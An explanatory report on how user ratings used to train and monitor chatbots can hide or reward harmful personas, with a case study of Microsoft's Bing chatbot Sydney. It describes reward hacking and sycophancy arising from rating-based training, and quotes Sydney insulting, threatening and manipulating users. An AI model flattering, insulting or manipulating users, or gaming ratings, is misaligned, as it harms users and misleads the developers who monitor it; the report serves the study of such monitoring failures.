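# Why user feedback can miss harmful or erratic chatbot personas

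## How user ratings are used to tune and monitor chatbots

Most chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Developers use the clicks to train later versions and to monitor how well the current one is working. A chatbot can still have good ratings while it insults, flatters or manipulates some of its users. Sometimes developers miss this behaviour because they rely on the ratings for monitoring. A separate problem sometimes arises in training, when the ratings reward the behaviour and a later version does more of it.

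### What a click sends to the developer

When someone rates a reply in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance* as it stood in August 2026. Anthropic has a similar rule for the consumer plans of its chatbot, Claude. In *Is my data used for model training?*, it says that when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it stores the entire conversation for up to five years, with the link to the user's ID removed. It may use the feedback to analyse its services, do research, study user behaviour and train models.

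Google collects even more context with feedback. If a user has turned off activity saving but sends feedback, Google also receives their last 24 hours of chats, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and accompanying privacy hub. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

Chatbot companies usually do not train on business customers' chats unless a user submits feedback. Anthropic's article for commercial products, also titled *Is my data used for model training?*, allows training on chats that users report through the thumbs buttons, though the owner of an organisation's account can switch rating off. According to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, Google does not train its foundation models on what people put into Gemini Notebook, its research tool, unless they give feedback. For Workspace accounts, it does not train on this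 material even if they give feedback.

Rating a chat often gives the developer permission to train on it. Users who have opted out of training may still add a whole conversation to the training data by rating it, but they add nothing if they just close the window after an unpleasant chat.

In these documents, none of the three companies specifies which training step uses the conversation or what share of replies users rate. The conversation could become an example for the model to imitate or data for a scoring system, and those uses would shape a chatbot's character differently.

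### From the click to a new model

The simplest way to use ratings is to count them. A developer can plot the daily share of thumbs-down ratings on a dashboard and investigate any jump. Ratings also help developers decide whether to launch a new version. In an A/B test, a developer gives each of two versions to a random group of users and compares how the groups behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update, lists the aggregate data the company compares: thumbs ratings, choices between two side-by-side replies, and usage patterns.

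Meta has published a detailed account of the remaining steps, which lead into training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on a reply by pressing and holding it. Users do this on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers built a dataset of one million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and labelled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. They over-sampled replies with hearts so that these made up 10% of the dataset.

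On this data they trained a reward model, which is a model that predicts a human judgement. It takes a conversation and a reply and gives a probability $p$ that the user will leave a heart. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss

$$-\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $y$ is the label. On later conversations, given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the reply with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

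A zero in this dataset means only that nobody left a heart. An insulting reply and a correct answer about train times both get a zero if the user reads them and moves on. Developers who also train on thumbs-down clicks have a real negative label, but only for the replies that somebody clicked on.

Reinforcement learning then makes replies with higher reward more likely. Meta's chatbot generated four replies to each prompt, and training made the reply that a reward model scored highest more likely. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety on their own sets of prompts, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Han and colleagues then varied the weight on hearts and tested the three resulting versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

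| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The chatbot got the extra hearts by becoming more cheerful, using more exclamation marks and asking about half as many follow-up questions. It also began to say goodbye too early. Users often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart in the training data. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still typing.

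Han and colleagues concluded that the hearts mainly affected the chatbot's personality. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where personality probably matters most. This is good evidence that light, sparse feedback from real users can reshape a chatbot's character. But it comes from one company and one kind of reaction, and the side effect they found was more silly than harmful.

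OpenAI has disclosed less about its version of this step. In its 2025 account, the company confirmed that the withdrawn update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal, but did not give the signal's weight. Its current help page does not make clear whether today's models learn from these ratings in the same way.

### Reward signals and monitoring signals

Developers can use the same thumbs-up as a reward signal or a monitoring signal. A reward signal is a score that training pushes the model to increase, while a monitoring signal is a measurement that developers watch without training the model on it.

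Meta used its heart predictor both to tune chatbots and to monitor them. Before training any chatbot on it, Han and colleagues checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them directly optimised for hearts. The predictor's average score correlated very closely (0.95) with the change in hearts in live tests, and they proposed using it, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less. After they trained on it, hearts rose as predicted but became a less reliable sign of a good conversation. Hearts could now rise because replies were kinder or because the chatbot said goodbye more often, and a chart of hearts alone would have shown either as success. The researchers found out which it was by reading replies and counting the word "bye".

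Relying on user ratings causes different problems in monitoring and in training. If a developer monitors only the ratings, a hostile chatbot that receives few of them goes unnoticed and stays hostile. If the developer trains on ratings that reward flattery, the next version flatters more. This can happen even when every user rates the chatbot.

### Users, annotators and feedback without a click

Human ratings shaped chatbots before the thumbs buttons did, but the people giving them were paid. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, picked them with a screening test and gave them detailed written instructions. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to give the preferred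 reply $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected reply $y_l$. For a single pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a probability.

Annotators like these differ from end users in ways that matter when a persona behaves badly. Ouyang and colleagues also had them record whether a reply was inappropriate for a customer assistant, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class, which a thumbs-down doesn't record. But the annotators had not written the prompts, and the researchers acknowledged that annotators might misread what the user wanted. The annotators also disagreed with each other in about 27% of cases. An annotator can spot a rude reply by applying a rule, but can't know how the fortieth message of a conversation felt to the user. Han and colleagues also object that annotators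 stand in for users whose goals and values they may not share.

Thumbs, hearts and choices between two replies are explicit feedback because the user gives a judgement on purpose. Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from behaviour, such as rephrasing a question, leaving, or coming back the next day. Explicit is the better word for the heart, which Han and colleagues call "implicit", because a user has to press and hold a message to leave one.

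*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a language model to find feedback in users' follow-up messages. The model sorted the feedback into repeating or rephrasing, pointing out an error with or without a correction, asking for clarification, and praise. Unlike a thumbs-down, a follow-up message can explain what went wrong. When the researchers gave the feedback to a large model and asked it to revise its reply, it resolved the user's problem in 89% of real cases, compared with 70% without the feedback. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring of these real conversations, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Feedback also improved results in a test with errors the researchers had planted, where human checks agreed well with the automatic scoring.

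The earlier paper *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the content of users' feedback messages helped a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this weaker result to the automated judges researchers use to compare replies. In real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

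Most of this work concerns wrong or incomplete answers, and it may not apply to personas. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only feedback that should apply to every user who asks the same question, and dropped matters of taste, such as a request for a vegan recipe. A complaint like "stop talking to me like that" could be either kind of feedback.

Return visits are even harder to interpret. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Hearts are therefore useful for predicting retention, but this finding does not show that users benefited from coming back.

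### Why one rating may not describe a persona

A persona is the character that a chatbot shows across its replies through its tone, its attitude to the user and the claims it makes about itself. Some bad personas show up in a single message, such as an unprovoked insult, but others are visible only across many. For example, a chatbot might praise every plan that a user proposes over a month, although each compliment on its own is ordinary politeness and might earn an honest thumbs-up. Nobody can recognise an erratic persona from one reply, because the problem is the change between replies. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile towards some users in 2023 under the name Sydney, did so mostly in long conversations.

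The training methods described above score one reply at a time. In InstructGPT's training, each episode ended once the model had answered a single prompt and received a reward. Meta's predictor used earlier turns as input, but no more than ten, so it could not link a heart in a long chat to something that happened thirty turns before.

Another difficulty is working out which part of a conversation led to the rating, which machine learning researchers call credit assignment. A user who clicks thumbs-down at the end may be annoyed by the last reply, by an earlier one, or by the chatbot's manner throughout. Han and colleagues tested a mild form of this problem on a public dataset. They trained one reward model on pairs of replies to the same prompt and another on single replies labeled good or bad. The model trained on single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the better reply. That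 is reassuring for ranking final replies, but the test did not measure whether a label at the end of a conversation can identify a pattern that ran through all of it.

### Undesirable by whose standard

The personas discussed here are hostile, erratic, flattering or manipulative. Whether one counts as undesirable depends on the standard used, and the easiest standard to look up is the developer's stated intentions. OpenAI sets out its intentions in the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) lists avoiding sycophancy (pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) among the default behaviours, and repeats a commitment to optimise for user benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI also acknowledges there that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. It tests models directly against the Spec using the evaluations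 presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), so it can monitor their behaviour without relying on user ratings.

Judging a reply by what the user wanted at the time is a different standard, and it sometimes excuses behaviour that would otherwise look bad. If a user asks the chatbot to roast them, OpenAI generally wants the model to go along with it, even though its default policy is against abuse. The same words would be hostile if the user hadn't asked for them, so anyone who reads the log without seeing the request could easily misjudge the reply.

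Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mostly record what pleased or annoyed a user within a few seconds of reading. They are reasonable evidence of what the user wanted at that moment, but much weaker evidence of the user's later interests, which may not become clear until long after the conversation. Someone about to quit a job on impulse may give an encouraging response a thumbs-up, then regret quitting a month later. Manipulation is a harder case because it can change what the user wants, so a positive rating afterwards is weak evidence that the chatbot treated them well.

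## How a good average rating can hide a harmful persona

Even when users rate honestly and know what is good for them, a good average rating can hide a bad persona for several reasons. Collecting more ratings helps with only some of these problems.

### Few replies get a rating

People rarely click the rating buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 regular users of a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The users sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. The researchers think engineers have little reason to interrupt their work to give a rating. If a hostile persona had appeared in 0.5% of the replies, users would have seen it about 180 times and, at the same rate, rated it about once.

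Other products get feedback at roughly similar rates. Users of an AI tool that reviews research papers upvoted 1.5% of its comments and downvoted 1.0%, according to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026). Hearts on Meta AI are rarer still, at 0.1%. Of the 40 products that researchers inspected for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), eight had no way for users to give feedback on the AI features.

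An average rating isn't biased just because users rate only a small share of replies. If they chose which replies to rate at random, 200 ratings would be enough to estimate approval to within about six percentage points. But that would be far too few to detect a rare problem. Users also don't choose at random, which can bias the average.

### Who rates and who does not

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of seeing a value depends on the value itself. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that chatbot ratings are like this, because people mostly rate when something delights them or, more often, when something breaks. Let $Q$ be the true share of replies that users find satisfactory. If satisfied users rate at a rate $r_+$ and dissatisfied users at a rate $r_-$, the approval that the developer sees is

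$$A = \frac{Q\,r_+}{Q\,r_+ + (1-Q)\,r_-}$$

which equals $Q$ only when the two rates are the same. Morandi and Viswanathan cite one product with 34% approval and an estimated true quality of 83%. By this formula, dissatisfied users would have had to rate about nine and a half times as often as satisfied ones. The figures come from the authors' own earlier filing, so they are weak evidence about chatbots in general.

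In that product, selection made the chatbot look worse than it was. Elsewhere, it may make a chatbot look better than it is. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues sampled about 564,000 rated interactions with Claude from October 2024 to November 2025, and users had given a thumbs-up in 79.8% of them. But Nam and colleagues found negative sentiment in about 7% of the messages that Google's engineers typed, and positive sentiment in about 1%. Part of the reason may be that satisfied people stop typing, which is how *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) explains finding praise in only 1.25% of user messages. National habits in using rating scales could distort ratings further.

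Only some users leave ratings, and it is hard to guess whether this would raise or lower a bad persona's average. A user the chatbot has just insulted might click thumbs-down at once, or might close the window without rating and never come back.

The ratings themselves can't settle the matter. Suppose that 0.75% of all replies get a thumbs-up and 0.25% get a thumbs-down, so that approval is 75%. Each row of this table fits those numbers exactly:

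| True share of satisfactory replies | Share of satisfied users who rate | Share of dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 75% | 1% | 1% |
| 95% | 0.79% | 5% |

More ratings would make the 75% more precise but wouldn't show which row is true. Morandi and Viswanathan try to address this by sorting conversations into topics, estimating quality within each topic, and weighting the topics by their share of all conversations instead of their share of ratings. In its basic form, the method assumes that within a topic, the chance of a rating doesn't depend on the quality of the reply.

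In tests on simulated ratings, with GPT-4's scores standing in for the truth, the raw average was wrong by 25 to 43 points. The best of several versions tested was wrong by 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough assumptions about how often users give a thumbs-up and how far thumbs-downs outnumber thumbs-ups. Versions without those assumptions were wrong by 22 to 33 points.

Even with a perfect correction, the method could miss a harmful persona because it estimates how many replies a person would call satisfactory. A flattering reply would count as a success if the user was happy with it.

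### A rare persona disappears in the average

An invented example shows how little a rare persona moves the average. A chatbot sends 1,000,000 replies and users rate 1% of them. A hostile persona appears in 0.5% of replies. Ordinary replies get 75% approval and persona replies get 40%. These are the expected numbers:

| | Replies | Ratings | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 995,000 | 9,950 | 7,462.5 | 2,487.5 |
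| Persona | 5,000 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 7,482.5 | 2,517.5 |

Overall approval is 74.825%, only 0.175 points lower than it would be without the persona. In general, the fall is the persona's share of ratings times the gap in approval, here $0.005 \times 35$ points. The sampling error (one standard error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.43 \text{ points}$$

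so chance alone will often move the average by more than the persona does. Even if every rated persona reply got a thumbs-down, approval would fall by just 0.375 points. Reading complaints at random wouldn't help much either, because the persona supplies about 30 of some 2,518 thumbs-downs, or one in 84.

With 100 times as much data, the sampling error shrinks to about 0.043 points, a quarter of the fall. An analyst could then be fairly sure the fall was real, but it would still be less than a fifth of a point, and approval moves for many other reasons. Sharma and colleagues report that monthly approval for Claude went from 83.5% in August 2025 to 81.2% in September and back to 83.7% in October. The September drop is 13 times the fall in the example. With about 43,000 ratings sampled each month, chance can't explain it, but a new model or a different mix of users might.

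If the persona gets 90% approval, the overall approval rate rises to 75.075%. An alarm that is triggered only by a drop in approval will then not go off, however much data is collected.

The example assumes that users rate the persona as often as anything else, that ratings are independent, that approval of ordinary replies does not change, and that the developer looks only at the total. If users rated persona replies ten times as often, there would be 500 ratings of the persona and overall approval would drop to about 73.3%, a fall of nearly four standard errors. If one user clicked thumbs-down 20 times, those ratings would not be independent, and the true sampling error would be larger than the formula gives.

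Sorting the existing ratings by conversation type could also expose the persona. Suppose it appears only in long conversations, which account for 2% of replies. That group has 200 ratings, 50 of them for the persona's replies, and its approval is 66.25%. The fall in approval is now 8.75 points, compared with a sampling error of about 3.1 points.

But sorting conversations into categories exposes a persona only if it is more common in some categories than in others. A developer who checks 50 categories of this size also has about a one in ten chance of seeing a fall this large in at least one of them through random variation alone. If the persona pleases people, approval in the long conversations rises to 78.75%, which looks like an improvement.

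*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed considerably between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The overall average could therefore change because people started using the chatbot for something else, even if its behaviour stayed the same.

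### One rating for a long conversation

Most feedback buttons ask about a single reply. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* reports that the products it inspected asked for feedback on a whole chat much less often. A user might give a thumbs-up to a useful fact in the fifth reply, then face a bizarre quarrel from the thirtieth reply onwards. If that thumbs-up is the only rating, the conversation is recorded as a success.

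Ratings also depend on where in the conversation people click. Nie and colleagues found that users often skipped the buttons when a character asked a clarifying question and rated the concrete answer that came later, so models trained to predict thumbs-ups scored long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, much as Meta AI's users did with hearts. The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns.

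Problems seem to be more common in long conversations. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the later ones contained feedback, most of it negative. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones, though a problem that the assistant can't fix would also make a conversation longer. Sharma and colleagues found that in most Claude conversations that risked giving users false beliefs about the world, the risk grew as the conversation went on. Microsoft reported early on that its Bing chatbot had 71% approval but took an odd tone in some sessions of 15 or more questions, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft*.

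### A click gives no reason

On a chart of ratings, a thumbs-down for a threat looks the same as one for a wrong date. For the paper-reviewing tool, the researchers had to sort the downvoted comments afterwards to learn what was wrong with them. According to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 71% were false alarms, trivial points or unreasonable requests for detail, and another 6% came from errors in reading the document. Users also marked 41% of the downvoted comments as resolved, compared with 24% of the upvoted ones. They may have been acting on criticism they disliked or clearing bad comments off the screen.

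Positive feedback is ambiguous too. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. When they read the conversations, they found that users praised the chatbot for not refusing an inappropriate request, and sometimes to coax it into harmful tasks. A system that treated all praise as a sign of quality would also learn from these cases.

The follow-up messages that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied do give reasons, but it is hard to find the feedback in such messages automatically. A small language model that Liu and colleagues tested on their fully labelled conversations found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

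People also disagree about which reply is better. In an experiment by Nie and colleagues, three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging. The researchers trained one reward model on a single randomly chosen judgement per pair. Tested against single judgements, its accuracy rose only from 59.0% before training to 60.2% after. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. The noisy judgements were good enough for training, but testing against them nearly hid the improvement.

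This suggests that noise may be a bigger problem for monitoring than for training. A preference too faint to notice on a dashboard could still change a chatbot, because training adds up small effects over many examples. But the annotators judged how engaging the replies were, so the experiment doesn't show that a preference for harmful replies would affect a chatbot in the same way.

### When users like the harmful reply

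These effects can weaken the warning from low ratings when users dislike a harmful persona. If users like the persona, their ratings make it look good despite the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average approval to Claude conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

They also found that such conversations made up a growing share of rated conversations over the year to October 2025, while approval rose from 75.7% to 83.7%. The risky conversations stayed below 10% of the sample, so they can't account for most of the eight-point rise, and better answers on ordinary tasks may explain much of it. But anyone who tracked only approval would have thought the product was steadily improving.

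Developers who use engagement in place of ratings have a related problem, because a reply can keep people talking without pleasing them. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested selecting replies by signals such as whether the user answered and how long the conversation lasted. Annotators preferred the replies chosen with one of the length signals to the baseline by 12 points. Yet these signals tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, possibly because people respond to provocation. So a version that people prefer overall can still be nastier some of the time. A signal that combined length with signs of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

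### How a user reward can change which reply wins

Developers usually train on several scores at once. In the simplest arrangement they add them together:

$$\text{total reward} = \text{primary reward} + w \times \text{user reward}$$

The primary reward might come from trained annotators and the user reward from a model that predicts thumbs-ups. The weight $w$ sets how much the user reward counts.

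Take another invented example. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid reply has a primary reward of 1.0 and a user reward of 0.3. A flattering reply has 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering reply wins when

$$0.6 + 0.9w > 1.0 + 0.3w$$

which means when $w$ is above two thirds. At a weight of 0.5 the candid reply wins by 1.15 to 1.05, and at a weight of 1 the flattering reply wins by 1.5 to 1.3. The primary reward still prefers candour by the same margin as before, but it no longer decides the result.

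Each prompt has a tipping point, the weight on user reward above which the flattering response wins. It equals the gap in primary reward between the two responses divided by the gap in user reward. A small weight changes the winner only where the two responses have nearly equal primary rewards. As the weight grows, flattery wins on more prompts and predicted approval rises, which looks like success, as the count of hearts did at Meta. Researchers have also used simulated users to test whether a model can learn to flatter only a susceptible minority.

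The example assumes that the scores have fixed scales and simply add up. The tipping point of two thirds depends on those scales, and doubling every user reward would halve it. The example also assumes that the primary reward can detect flattery. If annotators also like flattery a little and give the flattering reply 0.9, that reply wins at any weight above one sixth.

Other designs would protect the candid reply. If the developer rejects every reply with a primary reward below 0.7, the flattering reply loses at any weight. If the developer caps the user reward at 0.5, the flattering reply wins only if the weight is above 2.

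Sorting conversations by type helps less here than in monitoring. Both replies answer the same prompt, so adjusting the user reward for what is normal in business advice moves both scores by the same amount, and the same reply still wins. Sorting does help if the developer then gives user ratings less weight in the types of conversation where they are misleading. If user ratings have a weight of 0.3 for business advice, the candid reply wins by 1.09 to 0.87.

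Nie and colleagues took their primary reward from a model trained on annotators' preferences, rather than putting user signals directly into reinforcement learning. They used the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation as extra scores when choosing which sampled replies to train on. One reason was that their twelfth version had failed. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher more than 70% of the time, but it overused emojis, and engagement fell when real users tried it. The researchers then set a limit of 65% on how often a reward model should score a new version higher, because they thought a higher rate probably meant that training had exploited the reward model's mistakes.

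They caught that failure because the score and real engagement moved in opposite directions. A persona that raised both would have passed the same check.

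## The Bing chatbot Sydney and its pilot in India and Indonesia

A developer can also miss a persona that users plainly dislike. Microsoft tested a chatbot on members of the public for about two years before launching the new Bing in February 2023. At least one tester complained in writing that the chatbot had become abusive. When the same behaviour made headlines after the launch, a senior executive said nobody had complained of anything like it.

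### Two years of tests and several models

Microsoft first tested the chatbot, codenamed Sydney, in India in late 2020, according to a company statement quoted in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (MobileSyrup, 2023) reports that public tests followed in a small number of countries in 2021. Some users in India and China came across the chatbot in the first half of that year, according to *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* (Warren, 2023). It had its own chat window in Bing, with a notice describing it as experimental.

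Microsoft kept the codename Sydney while it changed the underlying model. Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, described the changes in tweets. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, collected them in his comments on the LessWrong forum post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*. Parakhin said that the first version ran on Turing-Megatron, a language model that Microsoft had developed with Nvidia, and that after "gradual iterations" Microsoft launched a version that ran on the best model OpenAI had produced.

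Jordi Ribas, who led search and AI at Microsoft, wrote in *Building the New Bing* (2023) that OpenAI shared a model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. He called it much more powerful than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. His team connected it to Bing's search index and named the combination Prometheus. Microsoft at first declined to identify the model, but *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023) names GPT-4 among the technologies behind the new Bing and says the company had worked with GPT-4 for months before its public release.

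It is less clear when testers in India began talking to the new model. Warren's unnamed sources said Sydney had "far less personality" until late 2022. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT 4 test market without users knowing* summarises a later New Yorker investigation, which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests involved GPT-4, then confirmed it after the New Yorker published. This account is second-hand, but Microsoft's confirmation makes it likely that some Indian testers used a version of the model that later caused trouble in public.

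### The complaint of 23 November 2022

A week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India started a thread on Microsoft Answers, the company's support forum, titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". The user wrote that Sydney "became rude" after being compared with a robot called Sophia. Mollman (2023) quotes the chatbot's replies in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. When the user threatened to report the chatbot, it answered that this was useless and added, "No one will listen to you or believe you." It also told the user, "You are irrelevant and doomed." After the user mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot called the user delusional or paranoid.

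In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, Willison (2023) quotes a reply from the thread that includes the words "I do not need or want your feedback."

Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Matsakis. A customer service representative replied but didn't seem to know which product the thread was about. She wrote that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?"

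This evidence calls for some caution because Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on the exchange when he asked. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out that the user also contributed to the quarrel by swearing at the chatbot and making threats as the conversation got worse. But the replies would have been hard to fake in November 2022, because the wider public did not yet know Sydney's manner and the replies closely resemble what other people reported three months later. The forum has since closed, but Willison links to an archived copy of the thread.

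### The launch and the limits on long chats

Microsoft opened a limited preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023, 76 days after the complaint, and announced it in *Reinventing search with a new AI-powered Microsoft Bing and Edge*. Warren's sources said the company had planned the event for late February and moved it forward to compete with Google's chatbot, Bard.

Hostile replies appeared online within days. Silicon Republic reported that when a user asked where *Avatar 2* was showing nearby, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and called the user "wrong, confused and rude". The outlet warned that screenshots of conversations are hard to verify, but several users and news sites had described similar replies. When a Tom's Hardware journalist asked the chatbot about its bad publicity, it named two people who had supposedly harmed it and said that it was willing to harm its enemies.

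The best-known exchange was more manipulative than hostile. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it was in love with him, and that he was not happily married.

Microsoft acknowledged the problem a little over a week after the launch, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023). It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The company offered two causes: a long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

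On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* (2023) explained that very long sessions confused the model. Users complained about the cap, and the next week Microsoft raised it to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Further increases brought the limit to 15 turns per session, the length at which Microsoft had first described trouble (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*).

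Microsoft was changing the chatbot's behaviour at the same time as it capped the length of chats, so it is impossible to tell from the public record how much the cap contributed to stopping the worst replies. Warren found on 23 February that the chatbot gave much more basic answers than before and refused many questions, including one about how it was feeling. Microsoft said in a later update that the team had improved some behaviours that had made replies "appear defensive or adversarial".

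### What Parakhin said about the pilot

On Sunday 19 February, Parakhin tweeted that the problem had surprised him. Sydney had run in several markets for a year, he wrote, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". His team had been focusing on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI, Microsoft's name for its work on preventing harm). When someone asked which markets he meant, he answered, "Mostly India and Indonesia."

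The next day, Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic drew attention to the November thread. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis, according to Matsakis.

Parakhin's first statement was wrong about what users had said, though he may have been honestly reporting what had reached him. He also didn't specify what he counted as feedback. If his team looked only at thumbs-downs, which give no reason, it could not have seen negative feedback "of this type". He didn't say in his tweets how many thumbs-downs the pilot received, or whether testers had a button to click.

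The pilot's length is also less impressive than it sounds. If Parakhin meant the year before the launch, OpenAI had not yet shared its new model with Microsoft during at least the first four months, so much of that year without complaints was a test of a different chatbot under the same name.

### What 71% of users approved of

In its post about the first week, Microsoft also reported that feedback on the new Bing's answers was mostly positive, "with 71% of you giving the AI-powered answers a 'thumbs up'".

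The post applies the 71% to answers, though people have often quoted it as the chatbot's approval rating. The sentence before the figure lists several features of the new Bing, including summarised answers, chat and content-creation tools. The sentence after it turns to chat and reports "healthy engagement" instead of a rating. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* took the 71% to refer to summarised answers in search, separately from chat.

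That is the most natural reading, although it isn't certain. Ribas used the term "Chat answer" for anything Prometheus generated. Bing could show one on the ordinary search page as well as in a chat, so the 71% may include ratings of single replies inside conversations. Nothing in the post suggests that anyone rated a conversation as a whole.

It is also unclear what the 71% is a percentage of. Windows Central described it as a share of the feedback received, whereas Knight's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days of testing* described it as a share of users. Microsoft's own phrase, "71% of you", also suggests a share of users. But that is hard to believe, because it would mean that most people in the preview had clicked a button that users of other products rarely touch. The figure could be a share of ratings or a share of the people who rated, and those differ if a few people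 rated a lot. Microsoft did not publish the number of ratings either.

Even with those details, the first-week figure has no baseline, because nobody outside Microsoft knows what approval was during the pilot or what it would have been without the hostile replies. The remaining 29% could include many users whom the chatbot had insulted, or almost none.

The figure is weak evidence that good ratings hid Sydney from Microsoft, because the company described the problem with tone in the same post that announced the figure. The post also thanked users for testing the service and gave a few two-hour chat sessions as an example, though some of those may have been long arguments.

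### Why nobody noticed during the pilot

For a complaint to reach the team, several things have to happen. The expected number of complaints that arrive is roughly

$$N \times h \times c \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of chats, $h$ is the share in which the chatbot turns hostile, $c$ is the chance that a user who meets the hostility complains in words, and $r$ is the chance that the complaint reaches someone who can act on it.

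Suppose 20 out of a million chats turn hostile. If one user in ten complains and half of the complaints get through, the team should expect to receive one complaint. It should also expect one if 1,000 chats turn hostile, the same share of users complain, and only one complaint in a hundred gets through. If complaints arrive independently, the team has about a 37% chance of receiving none in either case, although the second chatbot turns hostile 50 times as often. These numbers are invented, and Microsoft has not published real ones for the pilot, but they show why a lack of complaints alone is weak evidence of how a chatbot is behaving.

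Commentators and Microsoft have suggested several reasons for the silence, most of which concern $h$ or $r$. Culture could also matter, mainly through $c$, but the explanations below don't depend on it.

The best-supported explanation is that the pilot used weaker models for most of its run. Microsoft's spokesperson and Parakhin both said that the early tests used other models, and Warren's sources said that Sydney had far less personality until late 2022. If so, $h$ may have been close to zero for most of the two years, leaving users little to complain about. This can explain why 2021 was quiet, but not why the team missed the thread in November 2022, when the chatbot was already producing the kind of replies that later made news.

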